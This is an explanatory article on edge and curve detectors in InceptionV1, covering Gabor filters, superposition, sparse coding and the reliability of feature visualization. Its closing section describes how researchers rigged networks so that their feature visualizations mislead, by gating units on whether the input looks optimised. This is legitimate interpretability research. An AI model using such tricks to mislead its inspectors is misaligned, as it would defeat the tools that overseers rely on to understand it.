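# Edge and curve detectors in image classification networks

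## Neurons, channels and what it means to detect a feature

Edge detectors and curve detectors are units in artificial neural networks that give a high output when a small patch of an image contains an edge at a particular angle or a contour that bends in a particular direction. They appear in the early layers of image classification networks. The best-studied ones are in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A group including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, spent 2020 and early 2021 working out what ten of its curve detectors respond to and which connections produce that response.

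These units matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Perhaps the simplest approach is to find out what each neuron responds to, then interpret the connections between neurons. This approach has worked best for edge and curve detectors. It is harder to say whether it works elsewhere, or whether "ten curve detectors" is the right description of what InceptionV1 contains.

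### Convolutional layers

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. In InceptionV1's first layer, each filter spans 7 by 7 pixels and all three colours, which makes 147 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Then it shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole image. If the weights on the filter's left half are positive and those on its right half are negative, the sum is large wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, so the filter acts as a crude edge detector.

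A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Written out, the activation of filter c at position (x, y) is

a_c(x, y) = max(0, b_c + Σ w_c(i, j, k) · h_k(x + i, y + j))

where h_k is the k-th input grid (one of the three colours, in the first layer), b_c is the bias, w_c holds the weights, and the sum runs over every offset (i, j) inside the filter and every input k. A neuron "fires" when this value is above zero. The sum before the ReLU acts on it is the pre-activation, and it is useful in its own right because it shows how far below zero a silent neuron was.

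Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that maps where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer spans all 64, just as each filter in the first layer spans the three colours. Each position in a channel is technically a separate unit, but all the positions share one set of weights, so researchers usually count the whole channel as one neuron. For example, the label 3b:379 means channel 379 of the layer mixed3b.

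### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced the Inception design in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and used it to win that year's ImageNet classification challenge as team GoogLeNet. The challenge supplied about 1.2 million training images, each with one correct label out of 1,000. Some of the labels are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The team averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network, and the correct label was among the top five guesses for all but 6.67% of the test images.

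Those labels were the network's only guidance. Training adjusted the weights step by step so that the correct category scored higher. Szegedy and colleagues attached two extra classifiers partway up the network to help training, but these predicted the same 1,000 categories. Nobody supplied edges or curves as targets or built detectors for them into the network. An earlier vision model by Serre and colleagues had used fixed Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out from their centre and respond to edges or stripes at one angle. Szegedy and colleagues point out that Inception instead learns all its filters.

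The network is 22 layers deep. "Early vision" means the first five layers under the names that interpretability researchers gave them:

| Layer | Filter sizes | Grid of positions | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 28×28 | 256 | up to 59 |
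| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side | 28×28 | 480 | up to 91 |

The channels add up to 1,056. The receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect a neuron's value at one position. The filter sizes and step lengths determine its width. It grows quickly because max pooling, applied after conv2d0 and again after conv2d2, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 window and halves the grid's width and height.

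The two "mixed" layers are Inception modules, which run several branches in parallel and stack their channels together. Large filters over many channels take a lot of computation, so the branches with large filters start with a bottleneck. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch first uses 1×1 filters to reduce the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, then applies 96 filters of size 5×5. The curve detectors are in a branch with a bottleneck, which makes their weights harder to interpret.

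### Features, directions and neurons

The activations of a layer's channels at one position form a list of numbers called the activation vector. In mixed3b, each of the 784 positions has an activation vector with 480 entries. Each vector is a point in a 480-dimensional space with one axis per channel, and these axes are called the neuron basis. Any other direction in the space represents a weighted mixture of channels.

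A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with one neuron or several together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the OpenAI group's series on InceptionV1, identifies features with directions in a layer's activation space and adds that the direction is often a single neuron. This isn't guaranteed, because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, which can pick out a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. The ReLU does set single neurons apart, because it acts on each channel separately.

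Early evidence on how much this matters was mixed. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions looked just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) wrote that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons, which they thought was consistent with both results.

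A neuron is monosemantic when, in the wording of AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, a single feature determines whether it activates strongly. Olah and colleagues call such neurons "pure". A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55, five modules above mixed3b, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that cats and cars share some subtle property that people overlook, because the images that excite the neuron most contain eyes and whiskers, or furry legs, or shiny car fronts, and no common element.

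A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated features, and someone has to judge whether the features are unrelated. Variety alone is not enough. Channel 9 of mixed5a, for example, responds to several sorts of ball that look quite different from one another, but one label covers them all. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, too many to consider one by one.

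Superposition is one explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated features. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. InceptionV1 seems to contain an example. Its layer mixed4c has a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can still tell which one was present.

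### Dataset examples

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many real images through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. This shows how the neuron behaves on the kind of input it handles in practice, and can reveal an unexpected second class of images that also activates it.

Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading idea of what it detects. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379 are photographs of clocks. A person who saw only those might call it a clock detector. The activation is a single number for the whole patch, so it can't be used to tell whether the neuron is responding to the clock or just to its round rim. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled images across the neuron's entire range, from the strongest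 responses to strongly negative pre-activations. Weak responses matter because they are far more common than strong ones, and a neuron could behave differently at its peak than in the rest of its range.

Even across the full range, some of what the images show alongside a high activation will be coincidental. The images are also limited to what is in the dataset, and clean, isolated curves are rare in photographs.

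### Feature visualization

Feature visualization produces an image instead of searching for one. Because a network is differentiable, one can compute how a small change to each pixel of an image would change a chosen neuron's activation. The procedure starts from random noise, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 of these steps per image.

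Optimising an image to excite a neuron, without any constraints, gives high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in the world. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, or randomly shift, rescale and rotate the image a little before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A stronger option is to add a learned model of what real images look like, but then it becomes hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the added model.

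The main advantage of an optimized image over dataset examples is that everything in it is there because it raised the activation or because a constraint favoured it, so a clock would not appear just because clocks have rims. But the method ordinarily returns one extreme picture, with no information about moderate responses. It can also show only one of the things a neuron responds to. For channel 143 of mixed4a, the plain procedure gave an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which made fur texture the better guess. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon whose colour and texture happened to be close to dog fur. The discussion of curve detectors returns to how far such images can be trusted.

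### Reading weights

The weights show how a neuron produces its activations. Between two convolutional layers, the weights form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small two-dimensional grid, 5 by 5 for a curve detector. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position in the grid, it excites the later neuron if the entry there is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative.

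The grid means little without knowing what both neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. Feature visualizations serve as the names, so any mistake in them carries over to the interpretation of the weights.

Bottlenecks make the weights harder to interpret because the 32 squeezed channels are often polysemantic. The usual solution is to multiply the 1×1 and 5×5 weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them, and read the result as if it linked mixed3a to mixed3b directly. This gives each neuron in the 5×5 branch a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the 256 channels in mixed3a. The method seems to work well for curve detectors, but multiplying weights through intermediate neurons can be very misleading. For example, channel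 345 of mixed3b responds to a boundary between fine detail and blur, whichever side the detail is on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine detail excites it by one route and inhibits it by the mirror-image route. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the earlier neuron seems to have no influence even though its influence is strong.

There are also so many weights that researchers examine the largest and leave a long tail of small ones alone. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in those small weights. Still, researchers can test an interpretation of weights, unlike one of pictures, by building the circuit it describes. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and its artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's.

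### The dispute of 2020

None of this had settled whether network representations consist of meaningful features, by which Olah and colleagues mean features that respond to a property of the input that a person could put into words. They reported that some researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while others doubted it for several reasons. Geirhos and colleagues had argued in 2018 that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The same year, Morcos and colleagues questioned how much interpretable units matter compared with uninterpretable ones. Olah and colleagues also cite Donnelly and Roegiest's 2019 re-examination of a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a text model for the worry that people misread such neurons. On the most sceptical view, a label like "dog detector" comes from a person who sees dogs in the pictures and looks no further.

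Olah and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to vocabulary. A neuron that detects a texture found almost always on dogs and a neuron that detects dogs will produce almost the same top images, and people had no agreed way to express the difference. The fur neuron in mixed4a is a good example for the sceptic, because the first label that came to mind was wrong. But more careful use of the same tools exposed the error, which suggests a reply.

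Cammarata and colleagues argue that if neurons and their connections were meaningful throughout a network, there would be a path to reverse-engineering it completely. They accept that some neurons are not meaningful, so the open question is how many there are and where they occur.

Early vision is the easiest part of the network to study. It is close to the pixels, so one can trace every chain of neurons back to the image and view the first layer's weights directly as small colour pictures. It has only 1,056 channels across five layers, while the network's last module alone has 1,024. The stimuli are also simple to make. A short program can draw a curve at any angle, radius and colour, whereas the same test on a dog-head neuron requires a three-dimensional model of a dog.

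Curves are also a useful test case because nearly everyone accepted that first-layer filters detect edges, while many doubted that later neurons detect ears or faces. A curve is only a little more complex than an edge, but classical computer vision had arguably never solved curve detection in natural photographs. Convincing evidence of curve detectors would therefore refute the claim that no neuron past the first layer is meaningful. It would settle much less about higher layers, where 4e:55 is already a counterexample to the claim that every neuron detects a single feature.

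## Edge detectors

The filters that researchers most readily accept as edge detectors have a standard mathematical description, the Gabor function. It multiplies a wave by a bell curve. The wave supplies alternating light and dark stripes, and the bell curve makes them fade with distance from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

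Here x and y give a pixel's offset from the centre of the filter. The rotated coordinates u and v express the same offset, with u running across the stripes and v along them. Five parameters fix the shape:

- θ sets the angle of the stripes.
- λ is the wavelength, the distance from one light stripe to the next.
- σ sets how far the pattern extends before it fades. If σ is small compared with λ, only about one light band and one dark band remain, and the filter responds to a single edge. If σ is larger, several stripes remain, and the filter responds most to repeated stripes, such as the slats of a blind.
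- γ sets the proportions. Below 1, the filter is longer along its stripes than across them, so only a longer stretch of straight contour excites it fully.
- φ, the phase, slides the stripes sideways under the bell curve. At φ = 0 a light stripe sits in the middle with dark ones beside it, which matches a thin bright line. At φ = −90° one half is dark and the other light, which matches an edge. Adding 180° to any phase swaps light and dark everywhere.

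A trained filter is only a grid of weights, and a Gabor function matches it roughly at best.

### A three-by-three example

A 3-by-3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right is a very coarse Gabor filter with φ = −90°. In this example, brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the bias is zero.

If the patch is black on the left and white on the right, each row contributes 1 and the sum is 3. A flat patch gives 0 at any brightness, because the left and right columns cancel. If the patch is white on the left and black on the right, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit's output is the same for a reversed edge as for a flat patch.

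A second filter with every weight negated covers the missing case:

| Patch | Sum for the filter | Filter after ReLU | Negated filter after ReLU | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, light right | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light left, dark right | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last column is the absolute value of the original sum, because max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|. It is high when exactly one side is bright, and zero when both or neither are. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. No single unit can compute it directly from the pixels, because if brightening either side alone makes a unit fire, brightening both makes it fire more. Two layers can compute it easily, and Olah and colleagues found circuits further up InceptionV1 that compute XOR over more complex features.

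A filter and its negative together preserve information that a single ReLU would discard. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) points out that applying a ReLU to each splits the filter's response into its positive and negative parts. A later layer can subtract one part from the other to recover the signed value.

### Opposite pairs in trained networks

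The OpenAI group found that Gabor filters almost always come with a negated partner, both in InceptionV1 and in other vision models. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, had already measured this pairing in AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They scaled every filter to the same length and looked for the most nearly opposite filter in the same layer. They scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two filters, so a perfect negative scores −1. In the first layer the scores centred well below zero, while for random filters they centred close to zero. The scores drifted towards zero from the first convolutional layer to the fifth, so the pairing occurs mainly in the early layers.

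Shang and colleagues attributed the pairing of opposite filters to the ReLU, which discards negative values. They reasoned that a network that needs both polarities of an edge has to learn the same filter twice, with opposite signs. To test this, they replaced the ReLU with a function that outputs both max(0, s) and max(0, −s) for every filter, which makes the second copy unnecessary. The pairing disappeared in networks trained this way. This is better evidence than pictures of the filters, because removing the supposed cause also removed the effect.

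The replacement also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a network with half the filters and half the parameters had an average error rate of 36.2%, against 38.5% for the original. Shang and colleagues also tried keeping only the absolute value, which discards polarity. That network had an error rate of 37.2%, with twice as many parameters as the halved one. On the much larger ImageNet, they concluded that absolute values alone were not enough for the best results. Some units that ignore polarity are useful, but discarding it throughout a network seems to lose information that helps classification.

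### Complex Gabors in the second layer

In InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, each 1×1 filter takes a weighted sum of conv2d0's channels at a single position. OpenAI researchers named one family of these units "complex Gabors". A complex Gabor has positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including filters that are negatives of each other, so it responds to an edge at its angle whichever side is lighter.

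It also tolerates shifts in the exact position of the edge. For example, another 3-by-3 filter, with columns −1, 2, −1, corresponds to a Gabor with φ = 0. A step whose bright side covers only the right column gives −3. If the step moves one pixel to the left, the bright side covers the middle column too, and the sum becomes 3. After the ReLU, this filter responds only at the second position and the negated filter responds only at the first, so together they give 3 at both.

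As a long striped pattern slides under a Gabor filter with matching stripes, the response rises and falls like a cosine. Adding the ReLU outputs of the filter and its negative gives the absolute value of that cosine, which still drops to zero twice in every cycle. Adding another such pair, with stripes shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, gives |cos| + |sin|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. If the units could square their inputs, the sum would be cos² + sin², which is exactly 1 at every position. Adelson and Bergen's 1985 energy model, a standard account of position tolerance in the brain, uses this squaring. InceptionV1 has only sums and ReLUs, so it can only approximate a constant response.

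The max pooling between the two layers also makes the response less sensitive to an edge's exact position. The positions in each pooling window lie two pixels apart in the image, so an edge can move a little and still produce a strong value somewhere in the window.

The OpenAI group uses the term "union over cases" for a general pattern in which a network detects each version of a feature separately, and a later unit adds the detectors' outputs together. For edges, the versions differ in polarity and position. The later unit responds to more images than any of its inputs, but its activation does not show which version is present. The same pattern appears in later layers, where Olah and colleagues describe separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, which feed units that respond to both.

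### Simple and complex cells

The name "complex Gabor" comes from neuroscience. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports recordings from single cells in 40 anaesthetised cats that were shown patterns of light on a screen. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell has separate regions where light raises or suppresses its firing, with straight parallel boundaries between them. When light falls on both kinds of region at once, its effects largely cancel out. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map of the regions to predict, at least roughly, how a cell would respond to any other shape.

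Simple cells in the visual cortex work much like first-layer filters, with excitatory regions corresponding to positive weights and inhibitory regions to negative ones. Some simple cells had two regions side by side. They responded best to a stationary stimulus that Hubel and Wiesel called an "edge", meaning two areas of different brightness whose dividing line fell exactly on the boundary between the regions. Shifting or tilting the line slightly usually weakened the response greatly.

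The other 70 cells were "complex". Maps made with small spots of light did not predict their behaviour, and often could not be drawn at all. One cell responded to a horizontal slit of light anywhere in the lower half of its field, but much less to a slit a few degrees off horizontal. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from a row of simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the row excites at least one of them. They called the wiring diagram tentative and warned against taking it literally. They also noted that complex cells seemed to be the first stage at which cells became less selective than their inputs.

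The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 only partly resemble Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. In Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, tolerance to position comes from inputs at different places, while a conv2d1 unit takes input from a single position and gets its tolerance from filters with different phases and from max pooling. The complex edge cell they described in most detail responded to vertical edges across 16 degrees of the visual field, but replacing the edge with its mirror image turned excitation into inhibition. A complex Gabor unit, by contrast, tolerates changes in polarity as well as position, within limits. The complex cells they described that respond to slits are a closer match, because some of them fired both when the light came on and when it went off.

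### Why training produces edges

InceptionV1's training rewarded correct labels and nothing else, so it is not obvious why edge filters should appear. The best-known explanation comes from a model that had no labels at all. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns:

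I(x, y) ≈ Σ a_i · B_i(x, y)

The patterns B_i are the same for every image, while the coefficients a_i change from one image to the next. The model learned patterns that kept the following cost low:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ a_i B_i(x, y)]² + β Σ S(a_i / s)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second part penalizes activity, where β sets the strength of the penalty and s is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried several choices for S, including log(1 + x²), and got similar results from all of them. These functions give a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread over many. For example, with S(x) = log(1 + x²) and s = 1, the values of S add up to about 1.39 for two coefficients of 1, but S is only about 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total energy. A code that describes each image with a few active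 coefficients out of many is called sparse.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, with about 400,000 presentations. Nearly all the learned patterns were confined to one small area and striped at one angle and one scale. Their ratio of length to width averaged 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells. They responded to stripe widths spanning about 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 for the cells. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar, though the learned patterns are clearly stubbier.

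The training images matter more than the algorithm. Olshausen and Field's system learned single pixels when they trained it on artificial images of scattered single pixels, and gratings when they trained it on full-width gratings. The edge-like patterns it learned from photographs therefore come from both the structure of the scenes and the requirement for sparseness.

Principal component analysis, by contrast, uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels to find the perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance. The patterns it extracts from photographs spread across the whole patch and mostly look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field showed why pairs are not enough. They took a picture of squiggly lines and generated new images with the same statistics for every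 pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and the lines disappeared. When they matched the statistics of whole 3-by-3 blocks instead, the new images contained lines again. It takes at least three points to show that a contour continues in a straight line.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to InceptionV1, whose training doesn't require the first layer to reconstruct the image. It is plausible that similar pressures act on a classifier, since the ReLU sets many activations to zero and edges are a compact description of photographs that almost any later layer could use. But that is an argument by analogy, and classification might favour edges for other reasons, such as the usefulness of outlines for telling objects apart. Olshausen and Field's coefficients, unlike ReLU activations, can also be negative, so one pattern covers both polarities of an edge, which fits the account of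 negated pairs.

Sparse coding did not explain complex cells, which Olshausen and Field listed as an open challenge. Around 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained a model on natural images, using small groups of directions as features instead of single directions, and reproduced the complex cells' insensitivity to phase, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues note in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Fel and colleagues also trace today's sparse autoencoders back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 model. That model already allowed more patterns than the input has dimensions, with overlaps between them, and the follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied that case in particular. A layer in superposition would store its features in the same kind of overlapping set.

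### Edges and colour

The worked example used grey images, but a first-layer filter has separate weights for red, green and blue. Suppose the red weights are −1, 0, 1 across the columns, the blue weights are 1, 0, −1 and the green weights are all zero. A patch that is blue on the left and red on the right gives 3 from red and 3 from blue, 6 in total. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives 3 from red and −3 from blue, so the unit does not respond. A filter with −1, 0, 1 in all three colours gives 9 for the black-to-white edge and 0 for the blue-to-red one.

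Many first-layer units detect edges only between certain colours. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) trained an ordinary classifier and found, for example, a first-layer unit for a 45° edge with deep orange above and light blue below, and another for the same edge between light orange and deep blue. Reversing the colours of such a filter has the same effect as rotating it by 180°, so polarity and hue are harder to separate than in a grey image.

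Le and Kayal argue that no single linear unit can detect edges of all colours. They reduce each patch to three numbers, the differences between the average red, green and blue on its two sides. At an edge, at least two of these numbers are far from zero, whether positive or negative. In random noise, all three are close to zero. Plotted in three dimensions, the noise patches cluster around the origin and the edges surround them. A linear unit with a threshold can only divide this space with a plane, so, as in the XOR problem, it cannot separate the two groups.

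In a test of the argument, single units trained to tell 45° edges from noise had an average accuracy of 50% after 1,000 updates, the same as guessing. A small network with three first-layer filters and a unit to combine them reached 99.9%. So the task is easy with two layers, as with polarity.

A trained network could in principle learn to detect edges on its own. Le and Kayal looked for edge detectors in VGG-16, a 2014 classifier with small 3-by-3 filters, by generating 10,000 randomly coloured edges at each angle and as many patches of noise. They scored each neuron using the threshold that worked best on the test data, so the results are upper bounds on accuracy. The best neuron scored about 56% in the first layer, 60 to 63% in the second, and 87 to 98% in the third, depending on the angle.

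These figures need some care because the text describes the network as trained on ImageNet, while the results caption lists CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of photographs. VGG's first-layer filters also cover only nine pixels of a 25-pixel stimulus, which probably makes edges harder to tell from noise. InceptionV1's first-layer filters cover 49 pixels, so its scores might be better. The argument about planes still applies to them, since wider filters are also linear.

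Le and Kayal built a first layer that applies the same filter to each colour, takes absolute values and adds them up. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network's accuracy fell from 83% to 33% when they inverted the images into photographic negatives, while the network with the new first layer fell only from 78% to 76%. Ordinary networks seem to depend heavily on which colour is on which side of an edge. But colour itself also helps to identify objects in these datasets, such as a frog against green leaves, and some of the loss must come from inversion destroying that cue. The modified network is less accurate on the original images because it doesn't use the cue.

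### Units that do not fit the label

InceptionV1's first layer consists mainly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, like the first layers of other networks, but the OpenAI group described its filters as messy by comparison. The group guessed that the training signal, which starts at the output and works backwards, reached the lowest layers only weakly, but said it had no way of knowing whether this was the cause. InceptionV1 predates the general use of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and of Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's updates. Both make deep networks easier to train.

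The next layer, conv2d1, is only two layers from the pixels, but some of its units don't fit any edge label. The OpenAI group could not categorise channel 44, for example. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the layer and broke this channel down into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts, and complex Gabors. One of these features, a brightness gradient detector, appears to respond fairly consistently to one thing, although channel 44, the neuron most involved in representing it, responds to several.

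A neuron that deserves to be called an edge detector will still respond to things that are not edges. The filter with columns −1, 0, 1 gives 3 for a thin white line under its right-hand column, the same as for a full edge. It gives 2 for both a diagonal edge and an upright edge with two-thirds of the contrast. A later layer therefore has to compare its activation with those of units at other angles to distinguish a tilted edge from a faint one. Real filters are larger and can be more selective than this one. The simple cells Hubel and Wiesel studied were far more selective, and a tilt of 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to reduce a cell's response sharply or even abolish it.

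Most of these units are edge detectors in the sense that edges at one angle, often with particular colours and one polarity, activate them most strongly. But a high output does not guarantee an edge, and a zero output does not rule one out. Complex Gabors are more reliable detectors, at least with respect to polarity. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units respond best to a single longer line, and later layers use some of these to build curve detectors. These line units also respond moderately to partial matches, such as a small curve that follows the line for part of its length.

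## What the curve detectors respond to

Ten channels in mixed3b, two layers after the line units of conv2d2, respond more to a curve than to a straight line. Olah and colleagues say they respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. An arc of that radius spanning a mixed3b neuron's whole receptive field, which is at most 91 pixels across, turns through about 99 degrees and bulges about 21 pixels from the straight line between its ends.

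In their 2020 study of these ten neurons, Cammarata and colleagues considered it fairly easy to show that a curve is present when one of them fires strongly. They expected more disagreement over four further claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something else that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, over a large range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
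- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- Family: the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

Much of the evidence concerns a single neuron, 3b:379, because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work. Cammarata and colleagues expected the core ideas to apply to the other nine curve detectors. That is plausible if the ten are rotated versions of one another, but the first three claims then depend partly on the fourth.

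### How often 3b:379 fires

3b:379 outputs zero for most patches of most photographs. Its pre-activation averages about −200 across ImageNet and is above zero in only 11% of cases. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation reduces the number of patches by the same factor.

Cammarata and colleagues looked at random samples from along this range. The strongest activations came from curves similar to the one in 3b:379's feature visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly tilted or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away.

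### Causality

The photographs that excite a neuron most cannot establish what makes it fire, as the clocks among the strongest images for 3b:379 showed. Cammarata and colleagues relied heavily on feature visualization instead. Every image they optimised to excite one of the ten neurons contained a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link between curves and the neurons' firing.

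The group also used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among its inputs. The method multiplies each mixed3a activation by its multiplied-out weight into the curve detector. Each of the 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 products is the contribution of one mixed3a channel at one offset. A large positive product means the earlier neuron helped excite the curve detector on the given photograph, and a negative product means the neuron inhibited the detector.

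The 6,400 numbers are too many to make sense of by eye, so Cammarata and colleagues optimised an image to excite the mixed3a neurons in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. This produced a transparent grey drawing of what in the photograph had influenced the neuron. The drawings showed curves, and the researchers concluded that the neuron fired because of the curves and not because of other objects that happened to be in the photographs.

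Attribution is more informative than a gallery of top images, but it has weaknesses. The sum is exact only if one ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck between the two layers. Taking absolute values shows features that excited the neuron and features that inhibited it in the same drawing. The drawing is also a feature visualization, so it is only as reliable as that method.

### The dispute over feature visualization

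In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a channel does. They showed participants either feature visualizations or photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, along with others that have the opposite effect. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel. They were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% of the time after seeing photographs, and they were faster and more confident with photographs. With no reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

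Feature visualizations clearly helped, but the photographs that Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline helped more. This doesn't necessarily count against feature visualization, because if many of a channel's top photographs contain clocks, seeing them helps a person pick out another clock, whether or not clocks cause the channel to fire. The test photographs came only from the two extremes of the activation range, and Borowski and colleagues caution that less extreme photographs might give different results.

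In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested causal understanding more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in one where it reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. Anyone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which copy activates the channel more strongly.

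The study's 323 online participants chose correctly 67% of the time with feature visualizations, 66 to 67% with other reference images such as photographs, and 60% with no reference images. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that feature visualizations give people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives.

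This result provides little evidence about curve detectors in particular. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled channels from the 3×3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors are in the 5×5 branch. A 90-pixel square also covers almost all of a mixed3b neuron's receptive field, so it can't separate a curve from whatever lies next to it. But the experiment still undermines the general argument that a picture must reveal causes because an optimiser made it.

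Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose feature visualizations are deliberately wrong. In one demonstration they started with two units in InceptionV1's last layer, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for feature visualizations, including half-finished ones. Three new units then combine these signals, using a large constant k:

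B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so the large k silences B, and A has the same output as F. During feature visualization, E is 0, which silences C and makes A equal to D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

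A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on optimised images usually activating units far more strongly than photographs do. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive on every photograph and switch on only at these extreme activations. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

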